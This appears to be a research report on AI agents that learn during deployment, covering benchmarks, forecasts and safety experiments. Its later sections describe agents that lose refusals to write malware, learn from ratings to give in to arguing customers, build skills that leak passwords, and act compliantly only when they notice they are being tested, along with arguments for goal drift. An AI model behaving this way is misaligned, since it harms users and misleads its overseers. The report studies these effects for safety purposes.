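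An agent that judges its own work fairly well can still learn many false lessons. Suppose the refund agent gets 180 of its 200 daily cases right and 20 wrong. It notices half of its errors and mistakes 5% of its correct decisions for errors. If it writes a corrective note each evening for every case it thinks it got wrong, it will write ten notes about real errors and nine about decisions that were fine. Nearly half of the corrections in its memory store would then make it worse.

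The agent could write fewer bad notes if it knew when it was unsure. A well-calibrated agent that claims 90% confidence in each of 100 decisions will be right in about 90 of them. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* describes current systems as systematically miscalibrated and says that making models larger does not reliably fix this. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), which compares AI with the brain, attributes the problem partly to systems having no record of what they have and have not experienced. If this is right, a good memory store might improve calibration, because an agent could see that it had handled 400 lost parcels and only two damaged pianos. AISI offers another explanation, that training may reward confident claims, and a memory store would not change that.

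*Continual Learning Exam* provides some indirect evidence. In one run, agents could submit each assignment once. In another, agents that failed were told which broad category of requirements they had missed and could try again. Completion rose in 16 of 17 combinations of model and scaffold, by a median of 5.3 percentage points. With Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, it rose from 27% to about 40%. The agents had apparently failed to notice faults that they were able to fix. Some of the gain may come from the extra attempt rather than the hint, because the experiment did not separate their effects.

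### Keeping old skills

According to Transformer's article *Teaching AI to learn*, developers often limit catastrophic forgetting with low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The article compares these additions to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work for small changes but could not turn it into a motorcycle repair manual.

Agents that keep notes can lose skills as well, even though their weights never change. Many of them use a language model to condense their cases into general lessons instead of storing every case, and they revise the lessons as new cases come in. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) compared this step-by-step revision with condensing the whole batch at once. Performance was 17 to 38 percentage points lower with step-by-step revision. A deployed agent has little choice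 but to revise as it goes, because it cannot wait until all its cases are in before learning from them. But it can keep the original records and periodically rewrite its lessons from them.

Agents can also apply lessons to cases where they do not belong. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) had agents repair code over 12 rounds with recurring families of tasks. When all tasks shared one memory, an instruction from one family could hurt performance on another. Storing instructions by family and retrieving them only for that family raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816 with everything else held fixed. In a larger comparison over 27 pairs of task sequences, the separated memory beat the shared one by 0.063 and beat an agent that never updated its memory by 0.055, so sharing memory was slightly worse than never updating it. At the refund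 desk, a rule such as "offer a refund at once if the courier has lost the parcel" would be expensive if the agent read it for every case instead of only for lost parcels.

### What benchmarks of learning measure

Most tests of agents use separate tasks, so a stronger model scores higher whether or not it learns anything. A benchmark of learning needs a series of tasks in which early experience helps later, and a way to distinguish learning from the ability the model started with.

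*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest design. In one of its six tasks, an agent must answer 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with misleading labels. Prices, for example, are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent earns more if it finds an answer with fewer queries. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some of what the agent has learned becomes false. The other tasks include forecasting disease outbreaks and playing poker, and each depends on regularities that a model could not have learned in training.

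Each system faces the tasks with its accumulated experience and again without it. If $\bar r_{\text{with}}$ and $\bar r_{\text{without}}$ are its average rewards and $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward possible, its normalised gain is

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}.$$

A refund agent that got 60% of cases right without its notes and 70% with them would have gained 10 of a possible 40 percentage points, or 25%. The best system in the benchmark, with a gain of 25.4%, was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with no special memory. It kept the whole history of earlier tasks in its context window.

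Dedicated memory systems mostly did worse than full history. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept a notepad instead. ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% with GPT-5.4 and was the most expensive of all. An exception was Mem0, which picks out and retrieves relevant memories. It gained 20.2% with GPT-5.4, about the same as that model gained with full history. Asawa and colleagues also saw agents keep wrong early beliefs about the database despite feedback that their answers were incorrect.

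The benchmark separately measures two abilities that often conflict. Plasticity is the gain while conditions stay the same and the agent can adapt to them. Stability is the gain on the first problem after conditions change, when only older knowledge can help. The notepad with Sonnet 4.6 was the most stable but adapted less well, while full history and Claude Code adapted fastest. ACE showed almost no stability. A shop would want to know which kind of agent it has, because one that adapts quickly may learn to detect a new type of fraud within days but forget how to detect last winter's.

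*SCLATE* is more favourable, since every memory system it tested beat having no memory. But adding a memory system to the scaffold's built-in one lowered the score in 11 of 50 combinations. Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCL*, help explain why results differ. They built series of tasks in which later tasks could reuse solutions or evidence from earlier ones, and compared them with ordinary series with no guaranteed overlap. Memory designs differed clearly on the built series. Gains on the ordinary series were often small, and memory sometimes made agents worse. Measured benefits therefore depend heavily on how much the tasks have in common. Refund requests have a lot in common, so they are a good case for learning.

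The largest of these benchmarks, *Continual Learning Exam*, has 120 tasks with five assignments each, and an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. In one task, an engineer's assistant starts by listing the differences between two versions of a chip design and ends by writing warnings for customers who bought older chips. Even with hints and a second attempt, the best agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all assignments and completed 23.3% of the tasks.

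These scores do not show how much the agents learned. In the run with hints, the median system passed the first assignment in 62.5% of tasks and all five in 8.3%. A system with no memory and a steady 62.5% chance of passing each assignment would pass all five about 9.5% of the time. Later assignments have longer lists of requirements, so an even pass rate could be consistent with some learning or none. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that measuring the effect of retained knowledge would take a separate comparison, with the agent's memory reset before each task. The scores do show that scaffolds matter. The same six models completed an average of 28.2% of assignments in the Hermes-Agent scaffold and 16.8% in OpenClaw.

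The same work sorts learning agents into five tiers. At the first, fixed rules determine what the agent learns from, when it updates and how it stores the result. At the second, the agent makes these decisions itself within a familiar family of tasks. At the third, it can do so in unfamiliar fields without a new procedure from people. At the fourth, it designs its own investigations of a research problem people give it, and at the fifth, it also chooses the problems. *Continual Learning Exam* places products such as Codex and Claude Cowork at the first tier, with early signs of the second.

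Moving the refund agent up even one tier would change how the shop oversees it. Under fixed rules, the shop can just forbid the agent to learn from star ratings. Once the agent decides for itself what to learn from, someone has to check those decisions.

### Are weight updates necessary?

None of these benchmarks tested an agent whose weights change, so they don't settle the main dispute about learning in deployment, which is whether a frozen model with a long context and good notes is enough.

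Patel thinks a long context window is not enough for an agent to learn in deployment. The opposing view is that, although companies often say a new employee takes six months to become productive, a model could perhaps hold all six months in its context window. Patel replies that a model's working memory cannot keep growing as it learns from more users. People compress their experiences instead of storing everything, and he argues that this is part of what lets them generalise. He also objects to the waste. He estimates that a laboratory uses 30 to 50% of its computing power to serve users, who reveal which mistakes the model makes in real work, but almost none of this improves the model.

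A rough calculation supports Patel's point about size. If a refund case takes 1,000 tokens, six months of cases come to 36 million. Transformer puts the largest context windows at 1 to 2 million tokens, so the agent could hold about ten days of work at most. It has to select or condense the rest, and the agents in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* lost so much by condensing. Patel also cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that a model trained on short contexts may perform worse on long ones.

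On the other side, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz predicted in February 2026 that skills and context would mostly solve the problem and be "plenty good enough". He pointed out that developers release better models every few months, so anyone who had trained a model on their own experience would have to repeat the training on the new model or keep using the old one. Notes in plain language avoid this because the next model can read them right away.

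Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, changed his mind the same month after using new coding agents. He found that Claude Opus 4.6 would look through his earlier projects without being asked, find a problem that had come up two months before and allow for it in its new plan. He noted that an engineer might take weeks to learn such things, and that the model did it without a new learning method. The researcher Daniel Paleka proposed an even simpler method, which is to save all useful feedback in a text file and move any section that gets too long into a separate skill file.

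People disagree partly about what the agent has to achieve. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects language models to learn continually, but not in the way people do, and thinks that larger systems with more context will eventually be indistinguishable from ones that learn like people. Transformer quotes Mowshowitz as saying that models could transform the economy even if they never learned continually. Patel sets a higher standard. His example is a video editor that after six months understands his preferences and audience as well as a human employee would. Some of that knowledge may be hard to write down, as Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* argues about expertise that people acquire through repeated examples and small corrections. A file can hold a refund policy but may not capture an experienced clerk's sense that a complaint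 is slightly off.

The evidence so far favours context over elaborate memory systems, but it does not show whether context works better than updating weights. In *Continual Learning Bench*, plain context performed best but achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement. The test also favoured keeping the full history, because each series had only tens of problems and all of it fit in context. Cursor's updates to its coding model improved it by a few per cent, but from a much stronger starting point and with real users. A fair test would give the same model the same six months of experience, once as notes and once as changes to its weights.

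The answer may well be to combine context with weight updates. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst, expects systems to use context as a fast memory, then compress it from time to time into a small change to the weights and check that the new model still matches the old one. Google's research on models that alternate between "wake" and "sleep" follows a similar plan. An earlier Google design, Titans, adds a small memory network that updates its weights whenever it receives unexpected input, while the main model stays frozen.

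For oversight, the dispute is partly about whether people will be able to read what agents learn. If Mowshowitz is right, a manager can open the file and delete a bad rule. On Patel's view, nobody will be able to read what the best agents learn, so a company that insists on readable updates will have to accept worse performance.

### Forecasts

Forecasters disagree widely about when learning in deployment will work well, and they do not all mean the same thing by it. In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar jobs as easily as people do. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, replied that he would put the same milestone at the end of 2028. He and several co-authors had already published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a leading laboratory's model learns almost without interruption.

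Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, was more cautious in October 2025, while Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, was much more optimistic that December. In a small 2026 survey, AI safety researchers were asked how likely it was that learning agents would be widespread within three years.

| Who | When stated | What exactly is forecast | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | The leading model trains almost continuously and its weights change every day | Early 2027 |
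| Patel | June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person | 50% by 2032 |
| Kokotajlo | June 2025 | The same milestone | 50% by the end of 2028 |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | Developers work through the main problems of agents, including the lack of continual learning | About a decade |
| Douglas | December 2025 | Continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" | 2026 |
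| Mowshowitz | February 2026 | Skills and context turn out to be good enough | Clear within the year |
| Survey of safety researchers | 2026 | Agents that learn continually are widespread | 5 of 7 respondents below 50% within three years |

Patel and Kokotajlo are predicting the same milestone, but their dates differ by four years because they disagree about how AI will reach it. Kokotajlo expects AI to surpass the best human programmers first and then speed up AI research. Advances otherwise expected in 2032 would then arrive within about a year of that point. Anyone who doubts that AI will automate AI research has little reason to accept his date for learning on the job. In his later essay on learning in deployment, Patel still treats the inability to learn from scarce real-world experience as a basic obstacle that more of the current kind of training may not remove.

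Some of these forecasts are about AI in general. Karpathy's forecast of a decade covers everything he finds lacking in agents, including their intelligence and their use of computers, and he did not say how soon continual learning alone would come. Experts also disagree about whether general AI needs continual learning, so a forecast of general AI cannot serve as a forecast of learning in deployment. Some of the people AISI interviewed thought that general AI would be impossible without it. In the survey, four of six respondents thought it more likely than not that the first transformative AI, meaning roughly AI able to do the work of most full-time jobs, would learn continually. The other two gave this no more than an even chance.

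The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a scenario of slower progress in which the AI systems of 2030 remember relevant facts and carry out long tasks on a computer, but still lack a robust ability to learn new skills. The report does not assign a probability to this scenario.

Douglas's forecast has the earliest deadline. With about five weeks of 2026 left, learning through changes to the weights still appears confined to research and to narrow products such as Cursor's. If Douglas meant this kind of learning, he was almost certainly too early. His forecast is easier to defend if notes and long contexts count, but "solved" is still hard to reconcile with a best gain of 25.4% in June and fewer than a quarter of tasks completed in October. Amodei made a weaker claim in the summer of 2025, that there was some evidence the problem "is not as difficult as it seems". He gave no date,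 so it is too early to say he was wrong.

Mowshowitz's prediction still has a little time left and is harder to judge. He expected it to be clear by now, or very soon, that keeping notes was good enough. Agents that keep notes are widely used, and memory helps them when tasks are similar. But benchmarks show these agents relying on outdated beliefs and sometimes doing worse with memory than without it.

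*AI 2027* has been fairly accurate so far. It predicted that in early 2026 leading models would manage programming tasks of several hours but remain poor at long tasks in general. METR (January 2026) estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models that winter, had a time horizon of 320 minutes on its mainly technical tasks. The scenario also includes a model whose weights change daily, and Cursor can already update its model more often than that. But Cursor's model is not the leading one, and the scenario concerns a laboratory's most capable system, which might learn inside the company long before any customer used it.

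The survey deserves little weight as a forecast. Only seven people answered the question on timing, their estimates spanned 70 percentage points, and the organisers called it a low-effort exercise. One respondent expected to wait 10 to 15 years. Another said the survey's definition was too loose to support a prediction. The definition required lasting updates during deployment, efficient learning and no catastrophic forgetting, and two respondents took it to exclude an agent that writes skills for itself.

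One respondent gave a 40% chance that learning agents would be widespread within three years, but would have given 65% for working prototypes that cost, unreliability or security problems kept from general use. Another thought laboratories were already holding back because they cannot know what users will write, and so cannot control what the model would learn from them. Transformer similarly notes that malicious users could teach a model to be racist if it updated on everyone's feedback. Agents may therefore be able to learn on the job well before companies are willing to let them, and when companies become willing depends partly on how well anyone can check what an agent has learned.

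## Experiments in which learning made agents less safe

Researchers check whether learning has made an agent less safe by testing it before and after, or by comparing it with a copy that did not learn. Many of the tests are harmful requests, such as an instruction to write malware, and the score is the share that the agent refuses or carries out. Others set an ordinary task that the agent can do safely or unsafely. In most of the experiments described here, agents that had learned behaved less safely, in several cases after learning only from harmless work. The size of the decline varied widely, and a few agents became safer.

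This research is new. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for threats that build up over several sessions.

### Weights that change through practice

Shao and colleagues tested changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow, and they use the term "misevolution" for changes that lead to harmful results. To test changes to the weights, they used Absolute Zero, a method in which a model writes its own programming exercises, solves them, checks the answers by running the code and trains on the results. They compared four models trained this way, each with 7 or 14 billion weights, to the versions from before the training. All four had become less safe on every test they took, and safety fell even where the exercises contained nothing openly harmful. The table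 gives some of these results, along with results for other kinds of change.

| What changed | Agent or method | Weights in the model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Absolute Zero, general model | 7 billion | Safe answers to harmful requests | 64.0% | 59.5% |
| Weights | Absolute Zero, general model | 14 billion | Safe answers to harmful requests | 64.8% | 57.0% |
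| Weights | Absolute Zero, coding model | 7 billion | Refusals to write malware | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Weights | Absolute Zero, coding model | 14 billion | Refusals to write malware | 32.5% | 5.0% |
| Weights | SEAgent | 7 billion | Unsafe computer tasks completed | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Memory store | SE-Agent | 480 billion | Refusals to write malware | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Scaffold | AFlow | 72 billion | Refusals to write malware | 36.3% | 5.6% |

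The four models lost between 4.5 and 7.8 percentage points on general harmful requests. The two coding models went from refusing almost a third of malware requests to hardly any. Their training probably explains the difference, since it rewarded them for answering programming requests with working code and never for declining. In a separate run of 200 training steps, Shao and colleagues tested two models every ten steps and found a gradual decline.

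SEAgent operates a computer through its screen and mouse, and learns from tasks that a second model generates, which get harder as it improves. Shao and colleagues tested it on 140 cases from RiOSWorld, a set of risky computer tasks. Before this training, it refused to put a horrific picture into a video to startle people on social media. Afterwards, it opened an editor and began the task. Its rate of unsafe behaviour rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites, but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Each kind of task had only about 14 cases, so these rates are rough.

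One explanation for these losses is that practice overwrites safety training. Late in training, developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Rewarding it afterward for working code or finished tasks does not preserve those refusals, so they can fade through catastrophic forgetting. Shao and colleagues suggest that safety training is often shallow and therefore easy to erode.

The results are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. At least two of the Absolute Zero models started from base versions, which have not been through the stage in which developers normally teach refusals, so they had less of that training to lose. Practice may also have made the models more willing to attempt any task without making them forget anything. Unlike Cursor's Composer, none of these models trained on users' reactions, so they are only indirect evidence of what would happen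 to a refund agent that the supplier retrained on star ratings.

### Memories of harmless work

Agents with frozen weights also become less safe, which overwriting cannot explain. SE-Agent, a coding agent, records strategies from its past attempts and rereads them in later tasks. Shao and colleagues let it learn from 50 real software problems over three rounds, then asked it for 160 pieces of malware. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and its attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases after learning, it neither refused nor succeeded.

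*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of the cause. Seven models carried out harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household and stored what they learned. They then faced harmful tasks with the three most relevant memories in their context. On all three tests, every model carried out more of the harmful tasks than before. On BrowserART, a test of web agents, the share rose from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o. In the household, it rose from 30.1% to 39.0% for Claude.

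Memories lengthen the context, which might by itself make a model less cautious. To check this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o carried out 51% of the BrowserART tasks with memories it had built up as it worked, and 38% with the extra instructions. For Claude, the figures were 22% and 17%. The content of the memories evidently mattered more than their length. In a further test with GPT-4o, retrieving more memories at once made the agent less safe, even though each memory was harmless.

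Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one and found that the memories were mostly routines for getting things done. Some were general ("open, then place"). Others described an action that is fine in one situation and dangerous in another, such as lighting a fire in a house. An agent learns from memories of harmless work how to proceed, but rarely when to stop. Storing refusals as well limited the loss of safety, but the agent then did worse on harmless tasks, apparently because it refused too many of them.

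Some of the measured loss of safety was a gain in competence. In 39% of the household cases in which Claude went from safe to unsafe, the memory had mainly helped it format its output correctly. Before that, a formatting mistake had made it fail at the harmful task, and the test had counted the failure as safe. Any test that does not distinguish refusals from failed attempts has this problem. It may explain why the smallest model, with 8 billion weights, looked safest in the household test at the start, when it carried out only 15.6% of harmful tasks.

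A change to the scaffold can also reduce refusals without affecting the model. AFlow searches for the arrangement of steps that solves the most programming problems. The best arrangement it found made three attempts at each task and combined them by choosing among the answers. Refusals to write malware fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. If each attempt refused 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, all three would refuse only

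$$0.363^3 \approx 4.8\%$$

of the time, which is close to the measured figure. So each attempt may have been as cautious as before, while the step that chose among them tended to prefer a detailed answer to a refusal.

The evidence that reusing tools makes agents less safe is weaker. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks in which a tool written for the first task could be dangerous in the second, and on average agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of them. But they did not test agents that wrote new code each time, which might have done as badly. They also found that agents asked to package software from the internet almost never noticed hidden malicious code, and even the best model refused only about 7% of the time. This is a serious weakness, but models that don't learn in deployment have it too.

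### A good rule in the wrong place

In one of Shao and colleagues' examples, a tool removed names and phone numbers from customer records. This was adequate for that job, but the agent later reused the tool on medical records and left in ages and postal codes, which someone could use to identify the patients.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan et al., 2026) is a benchmark for this kind of failure. The agent is a personal assistant with access to 89 files about a fictional user, including emails, calendars, finances and health records. It first works through five tasks, with up to three attempts at each and feedback on whether it completed them. During this stage its weights stay frozen, but it can make lasting changes to one part of itself: its standing instructions, its procedures for handling memory, or its tools and skills. With learning switched off, the agent then takes five tests, each of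 which it can complete without doing anything unsafe. A copy that has not learned takes the same tests.

To prepare for a medical appointment, for example, the agent may need to combine a calendar entry, an email, an insurance record and a contact. If it concludes that it should always gather everything available, it might later send health details to an employer who only asked about a day off. In one actual failure, the agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default.

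Das and colleagues tested Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna. The agents that had learned failed 316 of 720 safety tests (43.9%), and the copies that had not learned failed none. The copies had no failures because of how the researchers chose the tests. For each series, they started with 12 candidate tests and kept five that the non-learning copy completed safely. They then rewrote each test up to five times, looking for a version that the learning agent failed and the copy passed. This method can show that learning causes failures, but it can't measure how often that happens.

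A fairer comparison includes every version of each test that the search tried. The learning agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 versions, or 32.2%, and the non-learning copies failed 833, or 24.3%. Only the learning agent failed in 514 cases, and only the copy failed in 242. Some of these differences are chance, because an agent can act differently each time it does the same task. Learning may also have prevented some failures while causing about twice as many. This comparison probably still exaggerates the effect, because the search looked for tasks that a learning agent would fail. The very small p-values that Das and colleagues report also overstate the certainty, because up to six versions came from each original test.

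In the selected tests, agents that could change their tools and skills failed 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for agents that could change their standing instructions and 37.1% for those that could change their memory. A mistake in a tool takes effect every time the agent runs the tool, but the agent may reconsider a note when reading it. Of the three models, Kimi K2.5 failed 60.8% of the tests and GPT 5.6 Luna failed 30.0%. Kimi K2.5 also judged the results for all three, which makes the ranking less reliable.

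An agent can also generalise from a bad task. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied the skill files that coding agents keep. Suppose a programmer asks an agent for a script that sends local settings files to a team address, and tells it to save this as the standard script. Many tasks later, someone starts a new project and asks for the standard scripts. The agent follows its skill file and sends the new project's settings, which may include passwords, to the same outside address.

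Mao and colleagues combined four agents, including Claude Code and Codex, with several methods for writing skills, all using the model MiniMax-M2.7. In all 21 combinations, the agent wrote at least one unsafe skill. In 19 it later retrieved one, and in 15 it did harm in a new session in which nobody had asked for anything harmful. An attacker had written half of the 18 tasks from which the agents learned. When the researchers replaced these with harmless tasks, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% of tasks to 1.5%. In a smaller experiment on two of the combinations, however, the agents did harm in 16% of new tasks even without exposure to malicious tasks, and in 35.3% after exposure to only three.

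The small effect of harmless experience does not necessarily conflict with the findings of Zhao and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Zhao and colleagues counted how often agents carried out harmful requests, while Mao and colleagues counted harm done during harmless requests. Together, the studies suggest that ordinary experience mainly makes an agent easier to misuse, and more rarely causes it to misbehave on its own. Both problems would cost money at a refund desk, where customers make harmful requests every day by lying about parcels.

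### How the refund agent learns to give in

An agent that learns from people's reactions may learn to please them. *MemEvoBench* gave nine models memory stores that mixed sound and misleading advice, then asked them three rounds of related questions or tasks, adding each response to the store. Without feedback, the average failure rate rose only slightly, from 75.9% in the first round to 80.1% in the third. When simulated users praised risky shortcuts and complained about caution, it rose from 71.6% to 87.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's failure rate on the questions fell from 67% to 55% without feedback but rose from 66% to 80% with it.

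Shao and colleagues found the same tendency in 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. They wrote each agent a history in which one kind of action had earned good ratings, then gave it a case in which that action would harm the user or the business. Seven leading models took the harmful action 71.8% of the time on average. In one case, an agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing to someone who had been shot. Without the histories, no model took the harmful action in any case.

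The refund agent could learn a similar lesson without making any mistakes. Suppose it decides all of a day's 200 requests correctly, granting 120 and refusing 80. It treats a case as a success if the customer doesn't write again, and it stores a note on each success. Perhaps 95% of customers who get a refund don't write again, compared with 40% of those who are refused. The agent then stores notes on 114 refunds and 32 refusals, so refunds make up 78% of its notes even though they were the right decision in 60% of cases.

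When a doubtful case comes in, the agent retrieves three notes and does what most of them did. If a share $p$ of the notes record refunds and the agent retrieves them at random, its chance of granting the refund is

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3.$$

With $p$ at 60%, this would be about 65%. At 78% it is about 88%, and the extra refunds tilt the notes further.

Each of these notes is true, since granting a refund does end complaints. But the lesson is faulty, because the shop wants correct decisions, and a customer's silence is poor evidence that a decision was correct. The effect is worst when a customer argues. Suppose the agent rightly refuses a claim and the customer replies angrily. The reply resembles earlier complaints that ended when the agent paid, so the agent retrieves those notes and grants the refund, even though it could still state the refund policy correctly if the manager asked. It now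 upholds its refusals only when customers don't insist, and people with false claims may well insist more than most.

Learning can make an agent less safe suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service with a 72-billion-parameter model and tested the agent with ten questions every ten rounds. Its safety was stable at first, then dropped sharply at round 60. In the logs, they found that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it linked refunds with good ratings. An agent can therefore pass several checks in a row and fail the next because of a single case, though one simulation with few test questions does not show how common such sudden changes are.

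### Agents that lost nothing or became safer

In six of Mao and colleagues' 21 combinations, agents did no harm in the new session, according to the main judge. One method, SkillOpt, caused no harm with any of the four agents, but this was partly luck. With OpenClaw, it wrote unsafe skills that applied very widely. The agent never retrieved them, but it might have with a different search method. Learning also made some agents less willing to do the attacker's tasks in the first place. Codex completed 65.3% of them without learning and 56.4% with SkillOpt. Three other combinations showed smaller drops, while in the remaining 17, agents completed more of the tasks.

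Memory also helped in part of *MemEvoBench*. In its workflow tasks, which involve tools such as email, two models failed 77% to 78% of the first-round tasks without memory. They did about as badly with a simple list of notes that included misleading examples, so memory was not what made them unsafe. With A-MEM, which organises notes and links them to each other, they failed 59% to 60%. On the question tasks, however, A-MEM was no safer than the simple list, and both were worse than no memory. Whether memory makes an agent less safe therefore depends on the task, what the notes contain, and how the agent stores and finds them.

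### From these experiments to frontier agents

Results from experiments that changed models' weights are the hardest to apply to the strongest models. The largest model in that part of Shao and colleagues' work had 70 billion weights, and those with detailed results had at most 14 billion. Absolute Zero and SEAgent also trained for performance alone, whereas a company retraining a large commercial model would probably include examples of refusals and test the result before release. But later training can also change the weights that produce a larger model's refusals, and there is little reason to expect size alone to prevent this.

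Memory studies included much stronger models. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the safest model on the web at the start, but it was not consistently better protected than the others. On BrowserART, its failure rate rose by 6 percentage points, compared with 11 to 14 for the other six models. Because it started from a lower rate, however, this was an increase of about a third, compared with less than a fifth for the smallest model. On the other web test, Claude's rate rose by 3.1 points and the smallest model's by 1.8. The three models in *SEABench* are more recent, and all picked up unsafe habits. These results make it unlikely that better models alone will solve the problem, though they do not give a failure rate for any current product.

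Several studies set out to provoke failures. *MemEvoBench* planted misleading memories, Mao and colleagues used an attacker, and *SEABench* searched for tests that agents would fail. The experiments on self-training, SE-Agent and memories of harmless tasks are better evidence of what happens without provocation, because their agents learned from ordinary work. But these experiments measured safety mostly with harmful requests, which may be rare in practice. A shop's agent will probably never be asked for malware, but if it stops refusing such requests in tests, it may have become more willing to comply in general.

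All the experiments were short compared with the refund agent's six months and 36,000 cases. Zhao and colleagues followed some agents for about 800 steps and found that safety was still declining. A careful manager might read the agent's notes each week and delete the bad ones, but nobody did either in these experiments.

None of these studies compared a learning agent with an equally capable one that does not learn, which is the comparison that matters most for oversight. In *SEABench*, agents that had learned completed 47.2% of the test tasks, while the others completed 35.7%. An agent that completes more tasks has more opportunities to disclose something it shouldn't, whether or not it gained its ability by learning. A better test would improve the non-learning agent's instructions until it completed as many tasks as the learning agent, before comparing how often each behaved unsafely.

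## Arguments about how an agent's goals could change

The experiments on learning agents measured behaviour, such as whether an agent refused a request or wrote an unsafe tool, but didn't establish what the agents were trying to achieve. A change of goal could be worse than a bad habit. A refund agent with a habit of giving in grants refunds to customers who argue. If its goal had become to end complaints, it might also make the complaint form harder to find, and it might follow the refund policy carefully whenever it noticed that a manager was testing it.

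Researchers call an AI system aligned if its goals and values match what its developers intend, and misaligned if they don't. A goal here means an outcome that the agent tends to bring about in many different situations, and it need not resemble a human desire. There are four main arguments that learning in deployment could change an agent's goals, and so far they rest more on reasoning than on evidence.

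### Training in workplaces

The simplest argument comes from *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*:

1. Before release, a developer chooses what a model trains on. It can remove exercises that reward bad conduct and add examples of good conduct.
2. An agent that learns well on the job may get most of its training after release, from work that nobody selected for its effect on values.
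3. Training makes an agent more like one that scores well by the standard used in training.
4. Some jobs reward conduct that the developer would not want.

Therefore, some agents will acquire values that suit their jobs and conflict with what their developers intended.

The essay supports the fourth premise by comparing agents to people. People who bill by the hour may become less honest about their time, and people who work in sales often get better at manipulating others. The essay also cites an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to do a simulated student's homework without obvious signs of AI writing. The agent may have learned only this trick, but training on one kind of misconduct sometimes makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. Researchers cannot yet predict when this will happen.

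The second premise is not true of most agents today. Even Cursor chooses the reward for its coding model and tests each version. A supplier that trained a refund agent on star ratings would also be choosing a reward, though perhaps without considering what values the agent would learn from the ratings.

The training method also affects how much an agent's values change. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) measured 15 aspects of alignment in models trained for new tasks. Safety, factual accuracy and controllability were often among the most vulnerable. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, caused the largest and fastest changes. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers also improved performance but changed alignment much less. This is reassuring for agents that learn from checkable work such as code, but less so for a refund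 agent, because no program can check whether a customer deserved the money.

A developer can limit these changes by charging a price for moving away from the original model. In a common form of this method, training minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The first term is the loss on the new task, as in elastic weight consolidation, but the penalty discourages changes in the model's behaviour instead of changes in particular weights. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the study of 15 aspects, a penalty of this kind reduced the changes from supervised fine-tuning but did not eliminate them.

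Another reply is that a model's good character may last through later training. Developers already train models to have stable traits such as honesty, and the essay predicts that this character training will become harder to override. It suggests giving a learning model a little more of this training each day before the updated version goes back to work. This would weaken the second premise, because some of the training after release would be aimed at good values. Nobody has shown how well it would work against years of contrary rewards.

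### Reflection on conflicting values

An agent might also change its values by thinking about them. Richard Ngo (2023), in *Value systematization*, describes a process in which an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. His main example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring mainly about maximising welfare. Combined with the essay's points about memory, the argument is:

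1. An agent with several values will meet cases in which they conflict or give no clear answer.
2. A capable agent will reflect on such cases, because planning often involves asking whether a subgoal is worth pursuing.
3. A simpler, broader value can settle the conflict, so reflection will sometimes replace several old values with a new one.
4. An agent with a lasting memory can keep the new value after the session ends.

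Therefore, a learning agent may end up pursuing a broad goal that nobody gave it.

Suppose a shop tells its refund agent to be kind, to be honest and to protect the shop's money. These instructions conflict when a loyal customer with no receipt asks for a refund. The agent writes in its notes that all three instructions exist to keep customers coming back. That goal covers most of what the shop wants, but it would also justify lying to comfort a customer.

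Ngo's more serious examples involve more capable systems. A system that values curiosity and access to more tools might come to value power in general. The change can also be good, as when obedience and human morality merge into doing what people would want under ideal conditions. But developers may be unable to predict whether the change will be good or bad.

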